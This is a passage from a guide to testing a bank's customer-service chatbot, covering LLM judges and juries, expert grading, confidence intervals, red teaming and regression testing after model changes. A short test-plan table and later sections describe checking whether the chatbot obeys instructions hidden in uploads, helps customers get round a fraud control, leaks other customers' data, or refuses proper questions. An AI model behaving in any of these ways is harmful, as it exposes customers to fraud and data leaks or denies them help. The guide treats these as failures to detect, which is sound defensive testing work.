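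The bank should therefore give the judge the relevant policy and ask narrow questions. "Does the reply suggest splitting the payment?" is much better than "Is this a good reply?" because a person can check the answer. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the chatbot, since a judge from the same family may share the chatbot's blind spots. PwC, which has built testing toolkits around LLM judges, lists this as a risk in a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, but says it has not seen the problem in its own assessments.

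Recent studies show that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of replies and asked which was better. On average, the judges matched the reference answer 92% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, but only 71% of the time on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Some of that gap may reflect debatable reference answers, but that is little reassurance for a bank whose own cases are debatable.

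A judge's accuracy also varies with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by adding the share of right answers they passed to the share of wrong answers they caught, then subtracting one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading biology answers from a small Qwen model, but 0.09, barely better than guessing, on biology answers from a small Gemma model. On maths answers, it scored 0.52 for the Qwen model and 0.40 for the Gemma model.

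These studies compared judges with benchmark labels and answer keys, so they are weak evidence of how often a judge would agree with a bank's fraud specialists. The bank can find that out only by having the judge and the specialists grade the same replies.

### Juries and Applause's method

Applause tries to reduce the risk of relying on one judge by using several. Its four-stage process has experts at the beginning and end.

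1. *Build a golden dataset.* Domain experts put together examples that people have validated. Applause adds to them as the experts resolve difficult cases.
2. *Generate prompts.* Models expand the dataset into a much larger set of prompts, including hostile inputs and rare situations.
3. *Use a jury.* At least three leading models from different families grade each output, and 98% of outputs get a second review before Applause records a result.
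4. *Audit the results.* Experts check a sample, with extra cases from those on which the models disagreed.

Applause's *Generative AI Testing* adds that the jury works from structured scoring criteria and that the company measures how far its members agree. The design is sensible, and more detailed than most suppliers publish. But Applause gives no error rates for the jury and does not explain where the right answers for the generated prompts come from. If a model changes £5,200 to £4,900 while writing variations of a prompt, the experts' original answer no longer applies.

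A jury can be more accurate than one judge because the other judges can outvote one judge's mistake. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote, and each misses 20% of the chatbot's failures. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two miss the same failure is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the jury misses 10.4% of failures, about half as many as one judge. If all three miss the same failures, the jury misses 20%, and the bank pays for three judges without catching more failures than one would.

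#### How independent the judges are

Studies from 2026 found that the errors of judges in real juries are far from independent. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of their GPT, Claude and Grok judges on RewardBench. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this jury it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

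Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. On each item, the models judged either how two sentences relate (for example, whether one follows from the other) or which of two explanations better fits a story. One hundred people labeled each item, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Jury and test | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct | Single judge correct |
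|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 92% (average) |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety | 3 | 1.4 | 68.0% | 71% (average) |
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% (best) |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% (best) |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% (best) |

A tester can identify the best single judge only by checking all the candidates against trusted answers, so it is a demanding standard to compare a jury with. A jury offers some protection against accidentally picking a bad judge. But a firm with a golden dataset can run that check, and may then do as well with one judge at a third of the price.

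It is less clear whether using different vendors helps. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with each other. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Mixing families is worth doing, but a supplier should not present it as a guarantee of independence.

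Adding weaker models may make a jury more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. The three-model jury still did best on RewardBench.

Shared errors also make it easy to overstate the evidence. Three judges who grade 400 replies produce 1,200 votes, but the tester still has only 400 replies. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote as a separate observation made a difference look statistically significant when a proper count did not.

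#### What an audit of disagreements misses

Correlated errors make the bank's jury less reliable. As a rough model, suppose the three judges all give the same verdict on 56% of failures and err independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56. The majority then misses 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 10.4%, or about 15.8% of failures. That is closer to the 20% a single judge would miss than to the 10.4% three independent judges would miss, though the correlation figure comes from a different task, so the result is only an illustration.

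In the same model, all three judges pass about 11.6% of failures, so experts who reviewed only disagreements would never see those failures. Kohli also found unanimous errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, which leaves about 29 mistakes. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all been wrong together.

Applause's experts review extra cases where there was disagreement, and presumably some unanimous ones too. A buyer should ask how many unanimous cases the experts reviewed and what share of them they overturned.

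### Human experts and golden datasets

Experts are usually the most expensive oracle, and the other methods often depend on them for reference answers. PwC's guest article calls it "nearly impossible" to get statistically meaningful results from human assessment. That seems too pessimistic for a job of the bank's size, since 47 hours of grading covers 1,400 replies, but it is much closer to the truth for a live service with 10,000 questions a day.

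Experts disagree, and the usual way of reporting agreement can hide how much. Suppose two of the bank's employees each grade the same 100 replies.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 85 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 replies, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of replies, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. The chance that both would pass a reply is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance that both would fail it is 0.1 × 0.1, which makes 0.82 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders have used:

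κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score is low because, of the 15 replies in the table that at least one grader failed, the graders agreed on only five. This is a serious disagreement because the test is meant to find bad replies.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common failures are. If each grader had passed half the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. A report should therefore include the whole table. It should also distinguish agreement from accuracy, since two graders who misunderstand the fraud policy in the same way can agree perfectly.

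To build a golden dataset, two experts should grade each reply separately, then discuss any disagreements and record the reason for each decision. Ragas, a company that advised on the pilot, suggests choosing one to three qualities to measure per reply, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the citation supports it. Disagreements about specific qualities are easier to resolve than disagreements about a single overall mark. Testers can first use the dataset to measure how often a judge is wrong, and later use it in retests.

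### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its results. Imagine a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies. It flags 10% of the chatbot's replies overall. If *f* is the true failure rate, the flagged replies consist of 80% of the failures and 5% of everything else:

0.10 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 67 are bad, and the judge flags 53 of them along with 47 good ones. Almost half its flags are false alarms, and it misses 13 or 14 failures.

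*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and gives a formula for the margin of error. That margin must reflect uncertainty about the judge as well as about the chatbot. If the judge wrongly flags five of 100 good replies in the golden dataset, the true rate at which it flags good replies could easily be 3% or 7%. At 3%, the chatbot's estimated failure rate becomes 9.1%, and at 7% it becomes 4.1%. Having experts grade more examples will narrow this range, but having the judge assess more replies will not.

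The golden dataset also needs enough bad replies. At a failure rate of 2%, 200 randomly chosen replies would contain about four failures, too few to show whether a judge catches 80% of failures. Testers can add failures from earlier trials and red teaming. But if these are more obvious than ordinary failures, the judge will look better than it is.

#### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the score that Fiedler uses, which is 0.75 in this example. A weak judge's score is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

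Reusing a judge's error rates for a new model is also risky. Suppose the bank's current model fails in 6% of replies and a new one fails in 8%, but the new model's mistakes are more fluent, so the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 80%. The judge flags 9.5% of the old model's replies and 8.6% of the new one's. Correcting both with the old error rates gives 6.0% and 4.8%, so the worse model appears better. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology test. The remedy is for experts to grade a sample of the new model's replies before anyone trusts the comparison.

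#### When to use people instead

Experts who grade a few hundred replies to measure a judge model could use those grades to measure the chatbot directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With the same number of human grades, direct grading gave a more precise result than using any of the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to beating direct grading, and on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini beat it.

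The case for human grading is even stronger when failures are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 2% of replies fail, an automated judge would have to be right about 98% of the time on both good and bad replies to beat direct human grading with a randomly chosen set. Few judges are likely to reach that accuracy on questions about fraud controls.

### Choosing oracles for the bank's plan

The bank can give each risk in its plan the cheapest oracle that is good enough.

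| Risk | Oracle |
|---|---|
| Wrong facts about limits, fees or timing | People grade every reply, and a script checks the document search |
| Help in getting round a fraud control | People grade every reply, using the bank's ruling on split payments |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | A script searches for the other invented accounts' details, and red teamers check for leaks in other words |
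| Obeying instructions hidden in an upload | Each hidden instruction tells the chatbot to use an odd word, such as "marigold", and a script searches for it |
| Refusing a proper question | People grade every reply |
| Failing a customer in trouble | People read each conversation |

A second person should grade 200 of the replies without seeing the first person's grades, which takes about seven hours. Once the two have settled their disagreements, these replies can start a golden dataset.

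The plan does not need an LLM judge for its pass marks. A judge is more useful for searching sets of replies too large for staff to read. If the bank runs 20,000 extra simulated questions and the judge flags 2,000 replies, staff can read a few hundred of those and a smaller random sample of the rest. They will probably find kinds of failure that the 1,400 graded replies missed, even if the judge is too inaccurate to measure how often those failures happen.

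## How many tests to run, and what a pass means

Even if the bank's graders made no mistakes, the test result would depend partly on luck, because the chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow and the testers picked only 300 of the many thousands of questions that customers ask. A tester learns nothing new by rerunning the transfer form's boundary cases on the same version, but the value of a chatbot result depends on the number of runs and how the testers chose the questions.

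### Why the same question gets different replies

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. The same question should then get the same reply every time, but it often doesn't.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 each time.

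Such tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from there.

The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. AI companies process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect how the software groups its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out this explanation, which comes from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company names varying load as the main reason why nearly all language model services are inconsistent, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A customer could therefore get different replies to the same request at different times, even with every setting unchanged.

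The effect can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a short set of competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a larger maths set, it was about one point. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed almost all the variation on both sets. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A bank that rents its model usually can't choose the arithmetic, so it should spread its tests over busy and quiet hours.

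It should also test at the temperature its customers will get. Suppose that at that temperature the chatbot leaves out the transfer limit in 5% of its replies to one phrasing. At temperature zero it may well include the limit every time, and testers would miss the failure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, lowering the temperature raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model is no better.

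### From a pass to a failure rate

A prompt that fails 5% of the time passes ten runs in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599). Testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. A pass therefore means much less than it did for the transfer form, and testers should report a failure rate with a range around it.

The bank's plan has 300 questions per language on limits, fees and timing, and allows at most 2% wrong answers. Suppose six of the English replies are wrong, which is exactly 2%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One good method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0.9% to 4.3% here. The chatbot has met the threshold in this sample, but customers could be getting wrong answers twice as often as the bank meant to allow.

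The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.4% to 3.6% here, which makes the chatbot look better than it should. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When the chatbot has no failures, the formula breaks down completely and gives a range of 0% to 0%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the results, has the same problem.

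Testers need an interval even if every reply is repeatable. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in model output, explains that a different random draw would have selected a different 180 prompts.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose all 300 replies are right. If the true failure rate is *p*, one run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

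(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 300 independent runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs, it is about 0.1%. The exact calculation gives the figure in the ISTQB syllabus, where Dussa-Zieger and colleagues require 299 tests, all passing, to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If the plan allows one failure, the same claim takes 473 tests.

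In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written requirements into a formal design language, and a checker sent errors back for correction. All 604 cases ended without an error. The paper puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.5%, and limits the claim to prompts like those in the test and the four models it used.

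Some testers use a two-sided interval instead, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and raises the 1% bound to 1.2%. A buyer comparing two reports needs to know which kind each firm used.

### Checking a claim about 10,000 prompts

In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of runs. A buyer can check this figure, since the chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

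| Independent runs | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 92,100 | 99.99% |

The claimed figure is therefore too low by a factor of about nine. It may come from the fact that a failure with a rate of 0.01% happens once in 10,000 runs on average, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's practical conclusion that testers can't find rare failures by brute force alone.

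The article also suggests reporting results as "one critical failure per 5,000 runs". If a tester has seen only one failure in 5,000 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about one in 200,000 to one in 900.

### Repeated runs are not new questions

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but replies to the same phrasing tend to succeed or fail together. In the bank's test of whether the chatbot helps people get round a fraud control, testers send 30 phrasings ten times each, and at most 1% of replies may suggest splitting the payment. If none of the 300 replies does, and the replies are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, which meets the threshold. In the extreme case, where each phrasing always gets the same advice, the testers have only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is 9.5%.

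Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of runs per phrasing and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same phrasing. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 replies are worth about 81 independent ones and the upper bound is roughly 3.7%. Testers who have seen no failures can't estimate ρ from their own results, so they should assume a high value.

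The bank should avoid the problem by changing this part of its plan to 300 different phrasings with one run each, which takes no more grading. The phrasings also need separate origins, because 300 rewrites of ten original messages would form ten clusters.

Large tests can contain clusters too. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error almost doubled for a maths test that asks the same 250 questions in several languages. The bank translates some of its English questions into Polish, so if it pools results across languages, it should treat a question and its translation as one cluster.

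Repeating questions still helps, but less than adding new ones. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, while asking twice as many questions once each halves the variance with the same number of replies.

Repeating questions helps more when results vary between runs of the same question than when they vary mainly from one question to another. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first set, which used small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question in the second set, which was about whether arguments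 were valid, so a tester would learn more from repeating those questions.

NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population that the list represents. If a regulator gave the bank 50 questions that the chatbot must answer correctly, only accuracy on that list would matter, so running each question many times would be the right test. To make a claim about customers in general, the bank needs new questions.

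### Whose questions the interval covers

The interval also applies only to the population the testers sampled. Suppose the bank draws its 300 questions from last summer's chats and finds no failures. In January it changes its overdraft fees, and one question in ten is now about the new fees. If the chatbot gets 30% of those wrong, its failure rate is at least 3%, well above the 1% bound from the summer questions.

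Conventional software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A test report should therefore state where its questions came from and which months they cover.

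### Ordinary customers and determined attackers

Testers cannot use a failure rate measured on customers' questions to judge the risk from attackers, because attackers can keep trying. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, a customer who happens to use the same wording will probably never see it work, but an attacker who uses a script to try it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

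One successful attack proves a weakness, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because no formula converts the attempts into a failure rate. The bank's plan requires that 20 hours of red teaming produce no disclosures. A pass means only that these testers, with the access they had, caused no disclosures in that time. The testers should report the hours spent, the number of attempts, the methods used, and how long the first successful attack took, if there was one.

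In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a method that falls between sampling and attack. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. They use that trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This could help the bank, whose chatbot gets a million questions in 100 days. But a forecast based on ordinary questions would not cover attackers, who choose their questions to cause trouble.

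### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing long before chatbots existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

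Butler and Finelli estimated how long a program would take to meet the aircraft requirement if testers fixed faults as they found them. They used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

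Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They showed that, for an observer who knows nothing else about the system, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same formula, a chatbot that has given 10,000 good replies has a 50% chance of answering the next 10,000 questions well, which is one day's questions at the bank.

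Other evidence can raise confidence, though usually not by much. If a developer's last ten systems all met their requirements, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. A buyer can conclude from a short test that failures are extremely rare only if they already believed it for good reasons.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but denied that it set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and that faster computers had made much longer tests practical. Doubt then shifts to other things, such as whether the test oracle is right.

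The bank faces this problem when testing whether its chatbot discloses customers' data. The chatbot answers about 3.65 million questions a year. To show with 95% confidence that it discloses data less than once a year on average, testers would need about 11 million runs with no disclosures. At the plan's 2,500 messages a week, that would take 84 years. A faster test copy of the chatbot would shorten that time, but a script that searches for account numbers would still miss a balance written out in words, however many runs it checked.

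For requirements that testing can't verify, Littlewood and Strigini list three choices: release the system with limited confidence, don't release it, or openly accept a weaker requirement. They also recommend designs that make evidence easier to collect, which is the most useful advice for the bank. If the link to account records only ever returns the logged-in customer's data, the model can't disclose anyone else's records through it, so safety no longer depends on the model behaving well 11 million times. Testers can check that link as ordinary software, using tests with right answers and a regression suite. They still need red teaming, because data could leak by another route, such as a shared log.

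### Writing the threshold into a contract

"At most 2% wrong" is too ambiguous for a contract, because it could refer to the sample or to the true error rate. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give the example of a 98% accuracy target that requires at least 589 of 601 tests to pass. That pass mark applies only to the sample. If the 601 tests were repeated many times with new samples, a system that is right exactly 98% of the time would miss the mark in more than 40% of the runs, and one that is right 97.5% of the time would reach it in about a quarter.

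Before agreeing on a rule, buyers should work out how often good and bad systems would pass it. For the bank's factual questions, three possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Passes if true failure rate is 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 6 failures in 300 | 97% | 61% | 20% |
| At most 1 failure in 300 | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| At most 12 failures in 1,000 | 79% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The first rule is the plan's present threshold, and it lets through one in five chatbots that fail 3% of the time. The second gives the bank 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 2%, but it rejects most chatbots that are twice as good as required. The third gives the same confidence and is much fairer to the supplier, but grading three languages takes 100 hours instead of 30. Even under the third rule, a chatbot with a 1% failure rate in every language has only about a 50% chance of passing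 all three tests, if the results are independent.

If 100 hours is too much, the bank can keep the first rule and make a weaker claim. With six failures in 300 tests, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 4%.

A term for the third rule might read:

> The tester will draw 1,000 English questions at random from the bank's chats of the past 12 months and send each one once to the agreed version of the chatbot, with the settings customers will use. The chatbot passes if no more than 12 replies contain a wrong or missing fact that matters, as defined in the grading guide. Replies that graders cannot settle count as failures. An unchanged chatbot may take the test only once.

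The last sentence is needed because, under the first rule, a supplier whose chatbot fails 3% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Letting testers stop whenever the score looks good has a similar effect. Sequential testing allows early stopping, but the contract must fix the stopping rule before the first run. The testing firm's fee should be the same whether the chatbot passes or fails.

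The contract needs separate terms for severe harms, because no affordable number of runs could show that they are as rare as the bank wants. For disclosure of customers' data, the contract can require the restricted link to account records, a full set of conventional tests on that link, and a stated number of red-teaming hours by people the bank approves. It should also let the bank switch the chatbot off at the first confirmed disclosure, even if it has passed every other test.

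## Retesting after the model or application changes

When a chatbot passes the bank's contract test, it is using one version of the model, one set of instructions and one set of policy documents. At least one of these will probably change within months, and someone then has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

### What a regression suite relies on

After a developer fixes the transfer form, testers rerun the regression suite. If a case that passed last week now fails, the fix probably caused the failure. That inference holds only if nothing else in the software has changed, the team knows what the fix changed, and each case always gives the same result on the same software. The chatbot doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, partly because so many people can change it.

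| Part | Example of a change | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new snapshot replaces the old one | The supplier |
| Prompt | A developer adds "keep replies short" | The bank |
| Retrieved documents | Staff upload a new fee schedule, or the search ranks pages differently | The bank, often outside the IT department |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks more messages about fraud | The bank or the supplier |
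| Tools | The link to account records returns balances in a new format | The bank or another supplier |

A change to one part can affect replies on an unrelated subject. For example, an instruction to keep replies short might lead the model to leave out the transfer limit.

### Changes the supplier does not announce

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each general name currently points to. Over 19 months, DeepSeek pointed the name "deepseek-chat" to ten successive releases. DeepSeek documented these releases, but an application that used the name would have switched models each time without any change to its own code.

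Tying the application to a dated snapshot helps, though the bank still has to trust the supplier to provide that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published evaluation. Moving an OpenAI model between OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's Azure can also change the replies, because Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's service does not.

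### How much hosted models have shifted

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, recounts that Chen and colleagues queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled maths, sensitive questions and code. Newer models can also be worse at particular tasks. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compared models on writing Python code, reports that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

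Facchini's own experiment is more relevant to a bank because it used a dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The model played an investor and decided how much to put into a start-up. The pitch stayed the same, and only the founders' names, genders and universities varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but the nine effects, taken together, differed between the two runs by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, a preference for French names seemed to disappear. A repeat five weeks later detected no further change.

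The evidence has two weaknesses. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own under the strictest test, so it is unclear which ones really changed. In 2025, Facchini's software did not record the model name that OpenAI returned with each reply, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code that sent the requests. The bank should log that name with every reply from the first test on.

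Suppliers also eventually retire pinned snapshots. Facchini tested four models in 2025, and a year later suppliers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which it had released the month before. Suppliers' notice ranged from none to six months. Pinning therefore gives the bank some control over when it changes models, but the bank may have only weeks to test the replacement.

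### Why "every test must pass" is a bad rule

Many teams release ordinary software only when every test case passes. Suppose the bank's suite has 200 cases and the chatbot fails each one 1% of the time by chance. The probability that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so this rule would block an unchanged chatbot in about 87% of runs.

Teams under pressure to release then tend to rerun the failed cases and accept the second result. A case that fails 30% of the time will pass at least one of two attempts 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), but a customer gets only the first reply. Huo and colleagues liken such cases to flaky tests in ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the code. Developers usually repair a flaky test, but when a chatbot's results vary, the bank may need to know about it.

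A better rule allows for the failures that chance will produce. In this example, an unchanged chatbot fails two cases on average and six or more in under 2% of runs, so six failures would be a good reason to investigate. The rule should still allow no severe failures, such as revealing another customer's balance.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the old version of the chatbot passes 460 of 500 prompts and the new one passes 445, a fall from 92% to 89%. If testers gave each version its own random sample of 500 prompts, they would divide the difference by its standard error, using the average pass rate of 90.5%:

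*z* = (0.92 − 0.89) / √(2 × 0.905 × 0.095 / 500) ≈ 1.6

By convention, a *z* of about 2 or more counts as a real difference. Two equally good versions would differ by at least the size of this fall about 11% of the time, so the bank could not clearly distinguish it from chance.

If both versions answered the same 500 prompts, testers can see what happened to each one.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
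|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 435 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 30 |

The 465 prompts on which the versions agree cannot show which is better. Of the other 35, the new version lost 25 and gained 10. If the versions were equally good, each of these 35 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The paired test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares the two counts:

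*z* = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

A fair coin tossed 35 times gives 25 or more heads only about 0.8% of the time. The totals are the same as before, but there is now good evidence that the new version is worse, probably by 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points.

Pairing helps because mostly the same prompts are hard for both versions, and comparing results prompt by prompt removes that shared difficulty. It helps much less if one version often passes prompts that the other fails. With 50 prompts lost and 35 gained, the totals would still be 460 and 445, but *z* would be back to 1.6.

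Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact form of this test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have made it worse. They found that treating the two scores as independent can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, and so hide real damage. Their method could detect falls in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a fall that small takes far more prompts than the 500 in the bank, where 0.3 points is one or two replies.

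#### Run the old version again

Both versions should generate new answers to the prompts, and the graders should not know which version wrote which answer. A common mistake is to build a suite from prompts the old version passed and compare the new version with those stored passes. Suppose a chatbot passed each of 200 prompts once, but fails each of them 5% of the time. If testers rerun the unchanged chatbot, it will fail about ten prompts. No prompt can change from fail to pass, because the suite contains no stored failures. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would be failures only about once in 1,000 tries, so the paired test would wrongly report that the chatbot had become worse.

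#### When to repeat runs

One run per prompt and version is usually enough for the overall comparison. Even between identical versions, some results will be worse and others better because of random variation. These differences roughly cancel out, but they make a real decline harder to detect. If two runs of the old version give different results on 60 of the 500 prompts, testers should add prompts or average several runs of each.

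Repeats are most useful afterwards, for checking which losses are real. Running each of the 25 lost prompts ten times on both versions produces 500 replies, or about 17 hours of grading. If a prompt drops from ten passes to four, the new version almost certainly handles it worse, but a drop from nine to eight is little evidence of a change. Testers should use these extra runs only to find faults and leave the score of 445 unchanged, because rerunning just the losses and counting any new passes can only raise it.

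#### An inconclusive result

A test that finds no significant fall does not show that the new version is as good as the old one. If the new version loses 20 prompts and gains 12, *z* is only 1.4, but the true change could be anything from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 3.8. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds "inconclusive" to pass and fail. If the bank decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points, this result is inconclusive and the testers need more prompts.

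### Finding regressions at lower cost

A better average score can hide a fault that matters to some customers. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested a software-repair agent on 500 tasks, which they divided into small groups called slices. When the agent's model was changed from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus, the share of tasks it solved rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but it did worse on seven of the 52 slices. In another test, with a different model, developers changed the prompt, mainly by rewording the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and the agent did worse on 28 of the 52 slices.

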